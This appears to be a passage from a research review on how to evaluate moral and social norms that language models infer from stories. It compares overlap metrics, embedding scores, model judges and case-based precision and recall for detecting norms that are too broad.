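| It is wrong to cheat on a chemistry exam. | Narrower | 0.82 |
| It is wrong to cheat. | Broader | 0.77 |
| It is wrong to talk in an exam. | About different conduct | 0.75 |
| It is wrong to be dishonest. | Much broader | 0.57 |
| You should never cheat on a test. | Nearly the same | 0.27 |
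| Students should do their own work in tests. | Nearly the same | 0.00 |

Half of the reference is the stock opening "It is wrong to," so a model that has learned this phrase earns credit whatever action it condemns. The score falls as the norm gets broader, but it falls much further for a good paraphrase. Neither a low nor a high ROUGE-L score therefore shows whether a norm is overgeneral. In the summarisation contests that Lin describes, β was so large that only recall counted, and with that setting the opposite norm would score a perfect 1.

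BLEU, a precision-based metric from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in the output also appear in the reference, and usually lowers the score if the output is too short. Every word and phrase in "It is wrong to cheat" appears in the reference about exams, so only the length penalty can lower its score. Researchers normally calculate that penalty over a whole test set, where longer norms can cancel it out. BLEU can therefore fail to penalize a norm that is too broad because it leaves out a condition.

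BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100, also depend heavily on the references. ClarityEthic, which writes a rationale before each norm, scored 6.1 on *Moral Stories* and 53.9 on ETHICS. For ETHICS, Sun and colleagues used a few fixed descriptions as references, such as "Justice: giving people what they are due," and the system scored high mainly because it had learned to repeat them.

### Comparing meanings

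Embedding similarity avoids some of these problems. Like ClarityEthic's triplet loss, it measures how close two norms are once a model has converted them into lists of numbers. It can recognise "You should never cheat on a test" as a paraphrase. But sentences on the same topic, even opposites, tend to be close together, and a broad norm is usually close to a narrower version of itself. The score is also the same whichever norm is the reference, so it can't show whether a generated norm is too broad or too narrow.

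BERTScore matches each word in the generated norm with the most similar word in the reference, using context to judge similarity. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two average similarities. Leaving out "on an exam" should lower the score, because those words would have no good match. In practice, the effect can be hard to see. When Zhang and colleagues tested six ways of generating norms for *Moral Stories*, the average BERTScores all fell between 0.886 and 0.892. Researchers sometimes rescale the scores to spread them out, but Zhang and colleagues did not.

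The diversity score that Emelin and colleagues used describes a whole set of norms, so it doesn't show which ones are too broad. A model could also raise its score by adding irrelevant details.

### When wording and human ratings disagree

In the *Moral Stories* experiments, giving T5 the situation and intention raised its BLEU score from 3.0 to 4.1 without making its norms more relevant. Emelin and colleagues also used BLEU and ROUGE-L to choose which model people would rate, though the models' scores were sometimes very close. With the consequences included, T5 scored higher on BLEU (4.3 against 4.1), while another model, BART, scored higher on ROUGE-L (25.1 against 24.8, on a scale of 0 to 100). A model that wrote good norms in different words from the references might have been excluded before people could rate it.

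The mismatch is larger in ClarityEthic's evaluation, which compared small models trained on *Moral Stories* with chatbots that had only received instructions. ClarityCoT is a version of the method that prompts GPT-3.5 without training it. The human ratings run from 1 to 3.

| System | Trained on the stories | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Plausibility | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 2.26 | 0.377 | 2.45 | 2.11 |
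| ClarityCoT | No | 2.80 | 0.435 | 2.55 | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o | No | 2.85 | 0.386 | 2.50 | 2.08 |
| BART | Yes | 5.38 | 0.397 | 2.28 | 1.95 |
| T5 | Yes | 5.42 | 0.384 | 1.73 | 1.79 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | 5.44 | 0.395 | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| ClarityEthic | Yes | 6.11 | 0.410 | 2.42 | 2.28 |

The three prompted systems had the lowest BLEU scores and the highest plausibility ratings. T5's BLEU score was more than twice GPT-3.5's, but raters found T5's norms the least plausible. The trained models had probably learned how the crowd workers phrased their norms, which raises the BLEU score even when the norm itself is poor.

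BLEU is more informative when the systems have similar training. ClarityEthic scored 5.47 without the triplet loss, which pulls together the norms for two actions from the same story. After only its initial training on rationales and norms, it scored 3.95, below the 5.42 of a T5 model that generated norms directly from actions. The rationale step therefore made the output less similar to the human norms until further training reversed the effect. Even with similar training, a higher score may reflect better phrasing more than a better choice of norm.

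ClarityEthic came first on relevance, but this rating also depends on the reference, because raters saw the reference norm and judged whether the generated one was relevant to it. For plausibility, they judged whether the norm was convincing as an assessment of the behaviour. In the sample question, Donald slurps his spaghetti and chews with his mouth open, and the reference is "It's considered polite to chew quietly with your mouth closed." One candidate, "It's rude to hog a table," should do badly on both ratings. "It's rude to have bad manners" could do well on both, although it covers far more than eating. Neither question is about how broad the norm is, so neither rating would reliably detect an overgeneral one.

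The ratings were also noisy. Sun and colleagues recruited 15 graduate students from English-speaking countries and gave each 20 actions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for plausibility was 0.07 for GPT-3.5's norms and 0.30 for ClarityEthic's. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most raters choose the same option, as Sun and colleagues point out, but raw agreement on the plausibility of GPT-3.5's norms was only 47%. The difference between 2.45 and 2.42 is too small to rank the two systems. Their description of the study also mentions five systems, while the results cover seven, so the ratings may not all come from one session.

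### A grade from a model judge

Zhang and colleagues designed NormScore to compare norms without rewarding similar wording. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the scenario, the reference norm and the generated norm. It gives whole-number grades from 0 to 4 for fidelity to the reference, relevance to the scenario, completeness and overall alignment. The overall grade is a separate judgement, not an average of the others, and

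NormScore = overall alignment / 4

Unlike the other scores, NormScore has explicit instructions about breadth. The judge should lower the completeness grade for excessive generalisation. A slightly too general norm can still get an overall grade of 3 if the guidance stays the same, while an overly generic norm gets a 1. In the exam example, "It is wrong to cheat" might therefore score 0.75 and "It is wrong to be dishonest" 0.25, while "You should never cheat on a test" should get close to full marks.

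NormScore could therefore detect an overgeneral norm, but it wouldn't identify the problem, because a score of 0.75 could equally mean that the norm left out a minor detail. Zhang and colleagues published only the overall results, so the separate completeness grades are not available.

The table shows their results for NormCraft's norm generator on the 1,000 *Moral Stories* test narratives.

| Norm generator | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | NormScore |
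|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.106 | 0.887 | 0.798 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 0.095 | 0.886 | 0.772 |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 0.114 | 0.888 | 0.852 |
| Trained (NormCraft) | 0.128 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The trained generator's norms were closest to the references in wording, but the judge preferred the norms from few-shot prompting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a norm more similar to the reference is not necessarily better. On their three sets of cultural norms, the trained generator scored highest on both BERTScore and NormScore. Its NormScore lead over few-shot prompting ranged from 0.015 on SafeWorld to 0.065 on held-out examples built the same way as its training data.

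Reasoning before writing lowered NormScore on all four test sets. The largest drop was on SafeWorld, from 0.478 to 0.357, but invalid formatting may have caused much of it. Outputs in an invalid format scored zero on every measure, and the average BERTScore on SafeWorld fell from 0.713 to 0.539, far below what valid norms usually score. On *Moral Stories*, BERTScore hardly changed, so the smaller drop in NormScore is better evidence that reasoning first made the norms worse.

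An older result shows that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of quality. The T5 model that Emelin and colleagues trained scored about 0.25 on the same test stories with the same information, nearly twice NormCraft's score. T5 was trained on 10,000 other stories whose norms averaged about eight words. NormCraft's generator was trained on cultural norms and prompted to include any essential condition, using as many words as it needed. A norm with a necessary condition can score lower on ROUGE-L simply because it is longer.

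### Coverage and Faithfulness

Coverage and Faithfulness, the metrics from NormCraft's main tests, grade the final answer to a user, not the norm that guided it. Suppose the judge finds cᵢ claims about norms in answer i, and mᵢ of them match the reference. Over N answers,

Coverage = (1/N) Σ 1[mᵢ > 0]

Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ mᵢ / max(cᵢ, 1)

The expression 1[mᵢ > 0] equals 1 if at least one claim matches and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three answers. The first makes one claim, which matches. The second makes four claims, one of which matches. The third makes no claims. Coverage is 2/3, or about 67%, and Faithfulness is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 42%.

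The Faithfulness metric measures agreement with the reference, but a norm needs more than that to be faithful. A claim can match the reference even if no one has tested how it classifies new cases. An unmatched claim may still be true, because the reference may leave out other genuine norms.

Whether these metrics detect an overgeneral claim depends on the judge's instructions. For SafeWorld, a claim matches if it concerns the same behaviour in the same kind of situation, and the judge isn't specifically warned about claims that extend a custom to too many people. For CultureBank, the judge is told to reject claims with a broader cultural scope or a stronger obligation than the reference supports. Such a claim would lower Faithfulness on CultureBank, but Coverage would stay the same if any other claim in the answer matched.

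### How reliable the judges are

In the human check of NormCraft's SafeWorld results, the kappa for Coverage was 0.68 between the two annotators, and 0.67 and 0.71 between each annotator and the judge. All three kappas were 0.73 for whether individual claims matched the reference. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators could see the judge's output when they reviewed the claims, which may have increased agreement on the matches.

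The judge overrated one system, the responder trained on the same scenes, giving it 64% for Coverage when people gave it 55%. In this sample, the judge put NormCraft only 6 points ahead of that responder, while people put it 18 points ahead. The judge's scores for individual answers also varied between runs. On a second pass over 483 answers, it gave the same Coverage verdict 93% of the time but exactly the same Faithfulness score only about 60% of the time. The averages moved by at most 1.8 points, so they are more reliable than the score for any one answer.

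NormScore, the only score here that explicitly checks for overgeneral norms, is also the only one that has not been validated against human grades.

The closest check comes from *VideoNorms* (2025), which tests cultural awareness in models that take video as input. GPT-5 graded how well generated norms and supporting evidence matched human references. Experts found a fault in how it applied the rubric in only 5 of 100 American cases and 6 of 100 Chinese ones. This is encouraging, but accepting a grade that looks reasonable is easier than arriving at the same grade independently.

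Results from *CURE* (2025) are less reassuring about breadth. Its automated judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.81 on 400 answers about culture. The human raters agreed least on specificity, which included distinctions between subgroups. Of the 78 cases where the judge and the people disagreed strongly, 38% involved fine subgroup distinctions, mostly in the specificity grades. A judge may therefore be weakest at detecting overgeneral norms that wrongly extend one subgroup's custom to everyone.

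Judges can also be too strict or too generous. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether answers agreed with documented norms. Each matched human labels about 86% of the time, but they accepted only about 49% of the answers, compared with 59% for people. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and one human annotator scored 1,238 answers, and the judge was too generous. On two of the four criteria, its average score was roughly ten times the annotator's, and the two agreed very little (weighted kappa of about 0.1). On a third criterion, kappa was 0.83. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct errors like these.

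A judge's accuracy can vary between communities too. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five judges' ratings of AI-generated stories with ratings by people from five African communities. The judges' correlations with Hausa raters ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, but no judge's correlation with AmaXhosa raters was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Good results on American norms are therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade norms from elsewhere.

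Other research has found errors unrelated to culture. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong ones were susceptible to several, although its examples, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models and people agreed most on a scale of 0 to 5. It also cautions against treating a judge's moral scores as objective truth, since they reflect standards embedded in the model.

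A reference norm limits how much a judge's own moral views can affect the grade, which is why the *VideoNorms* researchers expected no cultural bias. It helps less when the judge has to decide whether a missing condition matters. For example, a judge that treats white lies as wrong may dismiss a missing exception for them in a norm about lying as trivial. Machidon and colleagues found that models can reach the same verdicts as people while giving different moral reasons, so comparing a judge's verdicts with people's might not reveal such a view.

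### The limits of a single reference

All of these scores depend on how broad the reference is. Suppose a crowd worker had written "It is wrong to lie" for Omar's case. A model that wrote the same sentence would get full marks on all of them, even though that norm would rule out lying to keep a party a surprise. The 20-word norm about lying for gain, with its exception for games, would get a ROUGE-L score of 0.4. NormScore might also grade it lower, because the judge has instructions to penalise details that the reference doesn't support.

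More references would help with some of these problems. ROUGE can compare an output with several references and keep the best score. Social Chemistry 101 has up to five rules for each situation, but *Moral Stories* has only one norm per story. Keeping the best score would also reward a model for matching the broadest reference, so extra references would help more with recognizing good paraphrases than with judging whether a norm has the right level of generality.

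The references and ratings also come from particular groups of people. The *Moral Stories* writers were nearly all US residents, and 76.9% were white. Emelin and colleagues chose the raters from among these writers, so the raters probably shared many of their assumptions about which norm a story illustrated. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of models that judge images, makes the related point that agreement with human annotators does not establish whose judgements a model has learned to approximate.

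A model may also have seen the references before the test. Sun and colleagues excluded Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgements, from their comparison because its training data may have included their test stories. *Moral Stories* has been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on it too. A model that has memorised a reference norm can score well on every measure that uses that reference without inferring the norm from the action. GPT-3.5's low BLEU score suggests that it was not reproducing the references word for word, but having memorised their general meaning could still have raised its ratings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their *Moral Stories* test set was not untouched, because they had used it in earlier diagnostic work.

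## Checking that a norm is faithful and not overgeneral

A generated norm can closely match the reference norm and still misclassify a new case. To be faithful, a norm must fit the observed case, depend on the feature that mattered there, and classify new cases correctly. Fitting the observed case is not enough, because many wrong norms fit it too.

When Omar lied about his car, for example, he also broke "It is wrong to sell a used car" and "It is wrong to talk to strangers about money." New cases would soon rule out those two norms, but they might not show which feature of the lie mattered. If every test case came from a car advertisement, a norm about advertisements would fit the cases just as well as a norm about cheating buyers.

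Models can also reach verdicts similar to people's while attributing different motives to the person being judged. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judged whistleblowers. The models broadly reproduced the pattern of people's judgements, but they saw the whistleblowers as motivated more by concern for others and less by hostility than people did.

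### Treating a norm as a classifier

A norm divides cases into those it forbids and those it allows, so researchers can score it like any other classifier. Let T be the set of cases that the true norm forbids and S the set that the inferred norm forbids. Then

Precision = |S ∩ T| / |S|

Recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|

Precision and recall here count cases, rather than words as in ROUGE-L. An inferred norm loses precision if it is over-inclusive, forbidding cases that the true norm allows, and loses recall if it is under-inclusive, allowing cases that the true norm forbids. A norm about the wrong feature often has both faults.

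Suppose the true norm forbids 20 of 100 cases, including the original action. The table shows three norms a model might infer, all of which also forbid that action.

| Inferred norm | Cases it forbids | Of these, truly forbidden | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Too narrow | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| About the wrong feature | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

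Testing the norms against the original action shows no errors in any of them. Testing more violations would not show the broad norm's errors either, because it forbids all 20. Its errors are all in permitted cases, where it wrongly forbids 30 of 80. Three permitted cases picked at random would include at least one of these errors about 76% of the time, and five would do so about 91%.

Simple accuracy would be misleading here. The broad norm gives the right verdict in 70 of the 100 cases, but a norm that forbade nothing would be right in 80.

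Precision also depends on the mix of cases. If half the test cases were forbidden and half permitted, the broad norm's precision would rise to 0.73. If only one case in 100 were a violation, which may be closer to ordinary life, its precision would be about 0.03, and nearly all the conduct it flagged would be harmless.

On the five lies in the earlier table about Omar, "It is wrong to lie" has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 1. The longer norm about lying for gain, with its exception for games, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3.

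### Checks against the original evidence

Checking a norm against several observed cases is stricter than checking it against one, but bad norms can still pass. In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models sets of five to ten Chinese court judgments, with references to statutes removed, and asked for the rules that the judgments shared. Legal researchers had written their own rules for 216 of these sets. In one procedure, the model checked each of its rules against the judgments, kept the rules that applied to more than half of the judgments, and wrote new ones to cover whatever was missing.

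In five models tested with and without this procedure, it raised the average share of statutory rules found from 59% to 77%. Precision, the share of a model's rules that matched the researchers' rules, stayed at about 60%. The check may have helped keep precision steady while the models found more rules, but about four in ten of the rules that passed it still had no match. Some of these may have been sound rules that the researchers left out, though Fan and colleagues also report that the models tended to overgeneralise.

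The judgments also reflected unwritten rules, which are closer to social norms. The models found these less often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, found 75% of the statutory rules but only 43% of the unwritten ones. In one kind of unwritten rule that Fan and colleagues describe, courts often punish men more harshly than women for comparable offences. A model that inferred this could correctly describe what courts do without having found a norm that judges would defend.

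Another approach is to have a model check its own norms. Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NORMSAGE*, built a system that read dialogue five lines at a time, from sources such as television programmes and text messages, and used GPT-3 to write norms. GPT-3 then made two checks:

1. **Correctness:** GPT-3 answered whether the sentence was a correct or acceptable social norm, and explained why. The system dropped the norm if the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was below 0.7.
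2. **Grounding:** GPT-3 judged whether the dialogue supported the norm, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. The system dropped the norm if the probability that it was relevant was below 0.6.

The checks seem to have removed many poor norms. Human raters gave the norms an average of 4.1 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.8 for GPT-3's norms without the checks. On a separate set of 100 norms, half of them correct, GPT-3 classified 81% correctly and T0pp, a much smaller model, classified 82% correctly. T0pp also scored a correct norm above an incorrect one about 92% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-3. Fung and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have been biased toward accepting these norms because it had generated them.

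For grounding, GPT-3 chose correctly among the three options 68% of the time, and 80% when the question named the speaker whose conduct to consider.

Neither check tests how broad a norm is. In one dialogue, Jessica tells her homesick son that they have to make the best of their new home, just as she does when she pretends not to notice a neighbour's bag of dog mess. The system inferred that making the best of a situation is polite even if you dislike it. This sounds acceptable, and the dialogue supports it, but it also implies that a tenant should put up with a broken boiler. A broad norm is relevant to more dialogues than a narrow one, so the grounding check may even favour norms that are too broad.

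### Entailment between norms

Testing for entailment could show that one norm is broader than another, because a broad prohibition implies a narrower one but not the reverse. In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) used entailment to compare American and Chinese norms. They matched 3,069 situations from Social Chemistry 101 with questions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. For each situation, GPT-3 paired an American norm with a Chinese one, labelled the pair as entailment, contradiction or no relation, and explained its choice. Three people with long experience of both cultures then checked the results and corrected the label in 38% of cases.

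In one situation, someone is jealous of a best friend. The American norm is "You should be proud of people and not jealous of them," and the Chinese norm is "It is not appropriate to be jealous of your best friend." The pair is labelled entailment because both norms disapprove of the jealousy. But the American norm also covers jealousy of a colleague or a neighbour, and the label does not show this.

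A researcher could detect it by testing entailment in both directions:

| Does the inferred norm imply the true norm? | Does the true norm imply the inferred norm? | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Too broad |
| No | Yes | Too narrow |
| Yes | Yes | Same scope |
| No | No | Wrong feature, or only partly overlapping |

CH-Wang and colleagues did not run such a test. It would need a reliable statement of the true norm, and it would work poorly on generics, which have unstated exceptions and so don't strictly imply narrower norms.

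The explanations don't solve the problem either. When CH-Wang and colleagues gave a trained model the human-checked explanations, its accuracy at predicting the labels rose from 53.4% to 96.1%. They present this as evidence of the explanations' quality, but many of them probably gave the answer away. The one about jealousy, for example, states that both norms express disapproval. An explanation can make the label obvious even if it omits that one norm is much broader.

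### Changing one feature

To find out which feature a norm rests on, a researcher can change one feature of a case and compare what the norm implies about the new case with how people judge it. For example, the researcher could start with a case that the norm prohibits and people condemn.

| | The norm still condemns the changed case | The norm now allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **People still condemn it** | The norm rightly ignores the feature | The norm is too narrow |
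| **People now allow it** | The norm is too broad | The norm takes account of the feature |

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) pairs lying to save your public face with lying to save innocent lives. The norm "It is wrong to lie" covers both, so it is too broad if people excuse the second lie. The study used 73 such pairs to find the parts of language models that respond to moral content, but similar pairs could also test a written norm.

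Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to models' own verdicts in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 moral scenarios to alter their meaning. Their 374 US participants rated either the original or the changed scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

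| Original act, with the change in brackets | People: original | People: changed | GPT-4o-mini: original | GPT-4o-mini: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him (to shave him) | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |

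GPT-4o-mini's ratings fit a norm against cutting off an elder's beard for any purpose. Across all the scenarios, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points between the original and changed versions, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. Even the ratings of Centaur, a model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, changed by 1.25. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios but at 0.53 on the changed ones. Its almost perfect agreement with people on familiar cases was therefore weak evidence of how it would judge slightly different ones.

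These models are now old, and some of the changes were absurd, such as a person closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. The models were told that odd wording was not an error, but they might still have treated some of the changes as mistakes.

A change in people's verdict also doesn't prove that the feature belongs in the norm. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several kinds of context that can shift moral judgements, including emotional salience and how closely the people are related. A vivid description might make people judge a lie more harshly, but nobody thinks the norm against lying covers only vividly described lies. Someone still has to decide which changes in verdict reflect the norm, and the test covers only the features a researcher thought to change.

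### Rebuilding held-out judgements

A wider test is to hide some of people's judgements, infer principles from the rest, and see how well the principles reproduce the hidden ones. Findeis and colleagues used this test in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which infers principles from people's choices between pairs of responses. If p is the set of original choices and p(c) the set that a model makes when it follows a list of principles c, they look for the list that gives the highest

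agreement(p, p(c))

with a limit on the number of principles. Agreement is the share of choices that are the same, and guessing would give about 50%. The table shows some of their results. The invented tastes included preferring cats to dogs and green to blue.

| Choices to reproduce | Hidden while inferring the principles? | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
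| Invented tastes | No | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary preferences | Yes | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same preferences, reversed | Yes | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed, with about five times as much data | Yes | 34% | 61% |
| Group A's preferences | No | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| Group B's preferences | No | 57.1% | 61.5% |

On ordinary preferences, the principles slightly lowered agreement because GPT-4o already shared most of these preferences. We can learn little about the principles from a good score there. Reversing every choice removed this advantage, so the rise from 26.9% to 66.4% is much better evidence that the principles contained useful information. A test of social norms has the same weakness if the model applying the norm already knows how people judge such cases.

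The result also depended on which model applied the principles. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39.5% with the lists that GPT-4o had written for the reversed preferences. Clifford and colleagues later had different models apply the same principles. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with about 81% when one model made the judgement twice. The set S therefore depends on both the norm and the model applying it, so a norm that is precise when one model applies it may be too broad when another does.

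Clifford and colleagues' results also show how much a good fit can overstate success. A majority vote of the principles reproduced 69.5% of the choices used to select them but only 60.7% of the hidden ones, so its advantage over guessing shrank by nearly half. Many of the principles were either so narrow that they almost never applied or so vague that the model had to fill in the details.

To improve the principles, Clifford and colleagues discarded weak ones early and had a model rewrite the middling ones using cases where each had succeeded and failed. This raised majority-vote accuracy on the hidden choices to 64.6%. When a model judge applied the principles, accuracy rose by only one point, to 65.5%, perhaps because the judge was already relying on its own preferences where the principles were vague.

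Even a principle that predicts many new choices may rest on the wrong feature. In two large datasets, Findeis and colleagues found that choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched people's choices about 57% of the time. Probably few people chose a response because it was too long, but longer responses may have contained more information. Findeis and colleagues stress that quite different lists of principles can fit the same data equally well, and that a list can fit without containing people's actual reasons.

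*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tested whether models could use cultural norms they had inferred from repeated interactions in unfamiliar scenarios. Social reputation scores rose by 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, the two models that had improved the most earlier, but Qwen3-8B did not improve in the Saudi Arabian scenarios. A single reputation score can't show whether the remaining mistakes came from norms that were too broad or too narrow.

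Asking a model to state the rule in words can help separate these errors. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a test built from text games, scores both how well a model states a hidden rule and how efficiently it completes tasks governed by that rule. Both scores are needed because a model can succeed at a task while believing a rule it has invented. When Li and colleagues froze each model's belief before testing it in the simulated café, invented rules often did little to prevent success.

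### When there is no agreed true norm

All of these calculations require knowing what the true norm forbids. Li and colleagues knew because they wrote the norms themselves. For a real social norm, the set T has to come from people's judgements, which differ from person to person.

CH-Wang and colleagues labelled 432 of their 3,069 pairs of American and Chinese norms as contradictions. When a student tells a teacher that a classmate cheated, for example, the American norm is "It's wrong to be a tattle-tale," while the Chinese norm is that reporting the classmate is acceptable. A model that inferred the American norm would look faithful or overgeneral depending on whether the researcher used American or Chinese verdicts. Neither norm necessarily represents a whole country. CH-Wang and colleagues took the Chinese norms only from the most popular answers, and acknowledge that conflicting norms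 can coexist within one culture.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) argue that reliable labels are hard to produce because moral frameworks differ and bias is widespread, so they used an algorithm that seeks a coherent set of labels without human supervision. It outperformed the other models they tried on NormBank and ETHICS, and training on its labels worked at least as well as training on human ones. But both datasets contain human judgements, which they still needed to show that the method worked. A coherent set of labels could also reflect the norms of a different community from the one under study.

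Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving out contested cases. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) used only the 26% of samples on which all annotators agreed. This gives cleaner labels but probably removes many of the cases that would reveal a norm's limits. In Schröder and colleagues' experiment, people agreed less about the changed scenarios, where the standard deviation of their ratings averaged about 2.2 points, than about the original ones, where it averaged about 1.6. The changed scenarios were unusual cases, in which a norm's exact scope matters most.

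A better reply is to measure the disagreement. Let p(x) be the share of a community that condemns case x. Precision and recall can then use these shares instead of a single verdict:

Precision = (sum of p(x) over the cases in S) / |S|

Recall = (sum of p(x) over the cases in S) / (sum of p(x) over all cases)

Suppose everyone in a community condemns 10 out of 100 cases, half the community condemns another 20, and nobody condemns the remaining 70. The shares of the community that condemn each case add up to 20.

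| Cases the norm forbids | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 that everyone condemns | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Those 10 and the 20 contested cases | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Those 30 and 20 that nobody condemns | 0.40 | 1.00 |

No norm that simply forbids or allows each case can score 1 on both measures here, and the shares do not show whether the first or second norm is better. But the third norm is clearly overgeneral because it forbids 20 things that nobody minds. A researcher can therefore detect some overgeneral norms even when the community does not agree on a boundary.

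The accuracy of individual people is also a realistic standard for judging a model. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared each participant's average error with a model's error on the same scenarios. A model that predicts a group's norms better than most of the group's members do has learned a good deal about those norms, even if its predictions are far from perfect.

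However, an average can hide groups with opposing preferences. When GPT-4o followed the principles inferred from Group A's preferences, it matched 77% of that group's choices but only 38% of Group B's. Findeis and colleagues picked these groups because their preferences were unusual, so the difference is probably larger than it would be between most groups. Scoring each community separately would reveal such a split, but someone has to decide how to divide people into communities.

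On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on what people expect of one another, so the share of people who condemn an act doesn't fully measure it. Members of a group may privately excuse conduct that each believes the others condemn, so a survey would have to ask both what people condemn and what they think others condemn. The choice of test cases alone can also change a norm's precision from 0.40 to 0.73.
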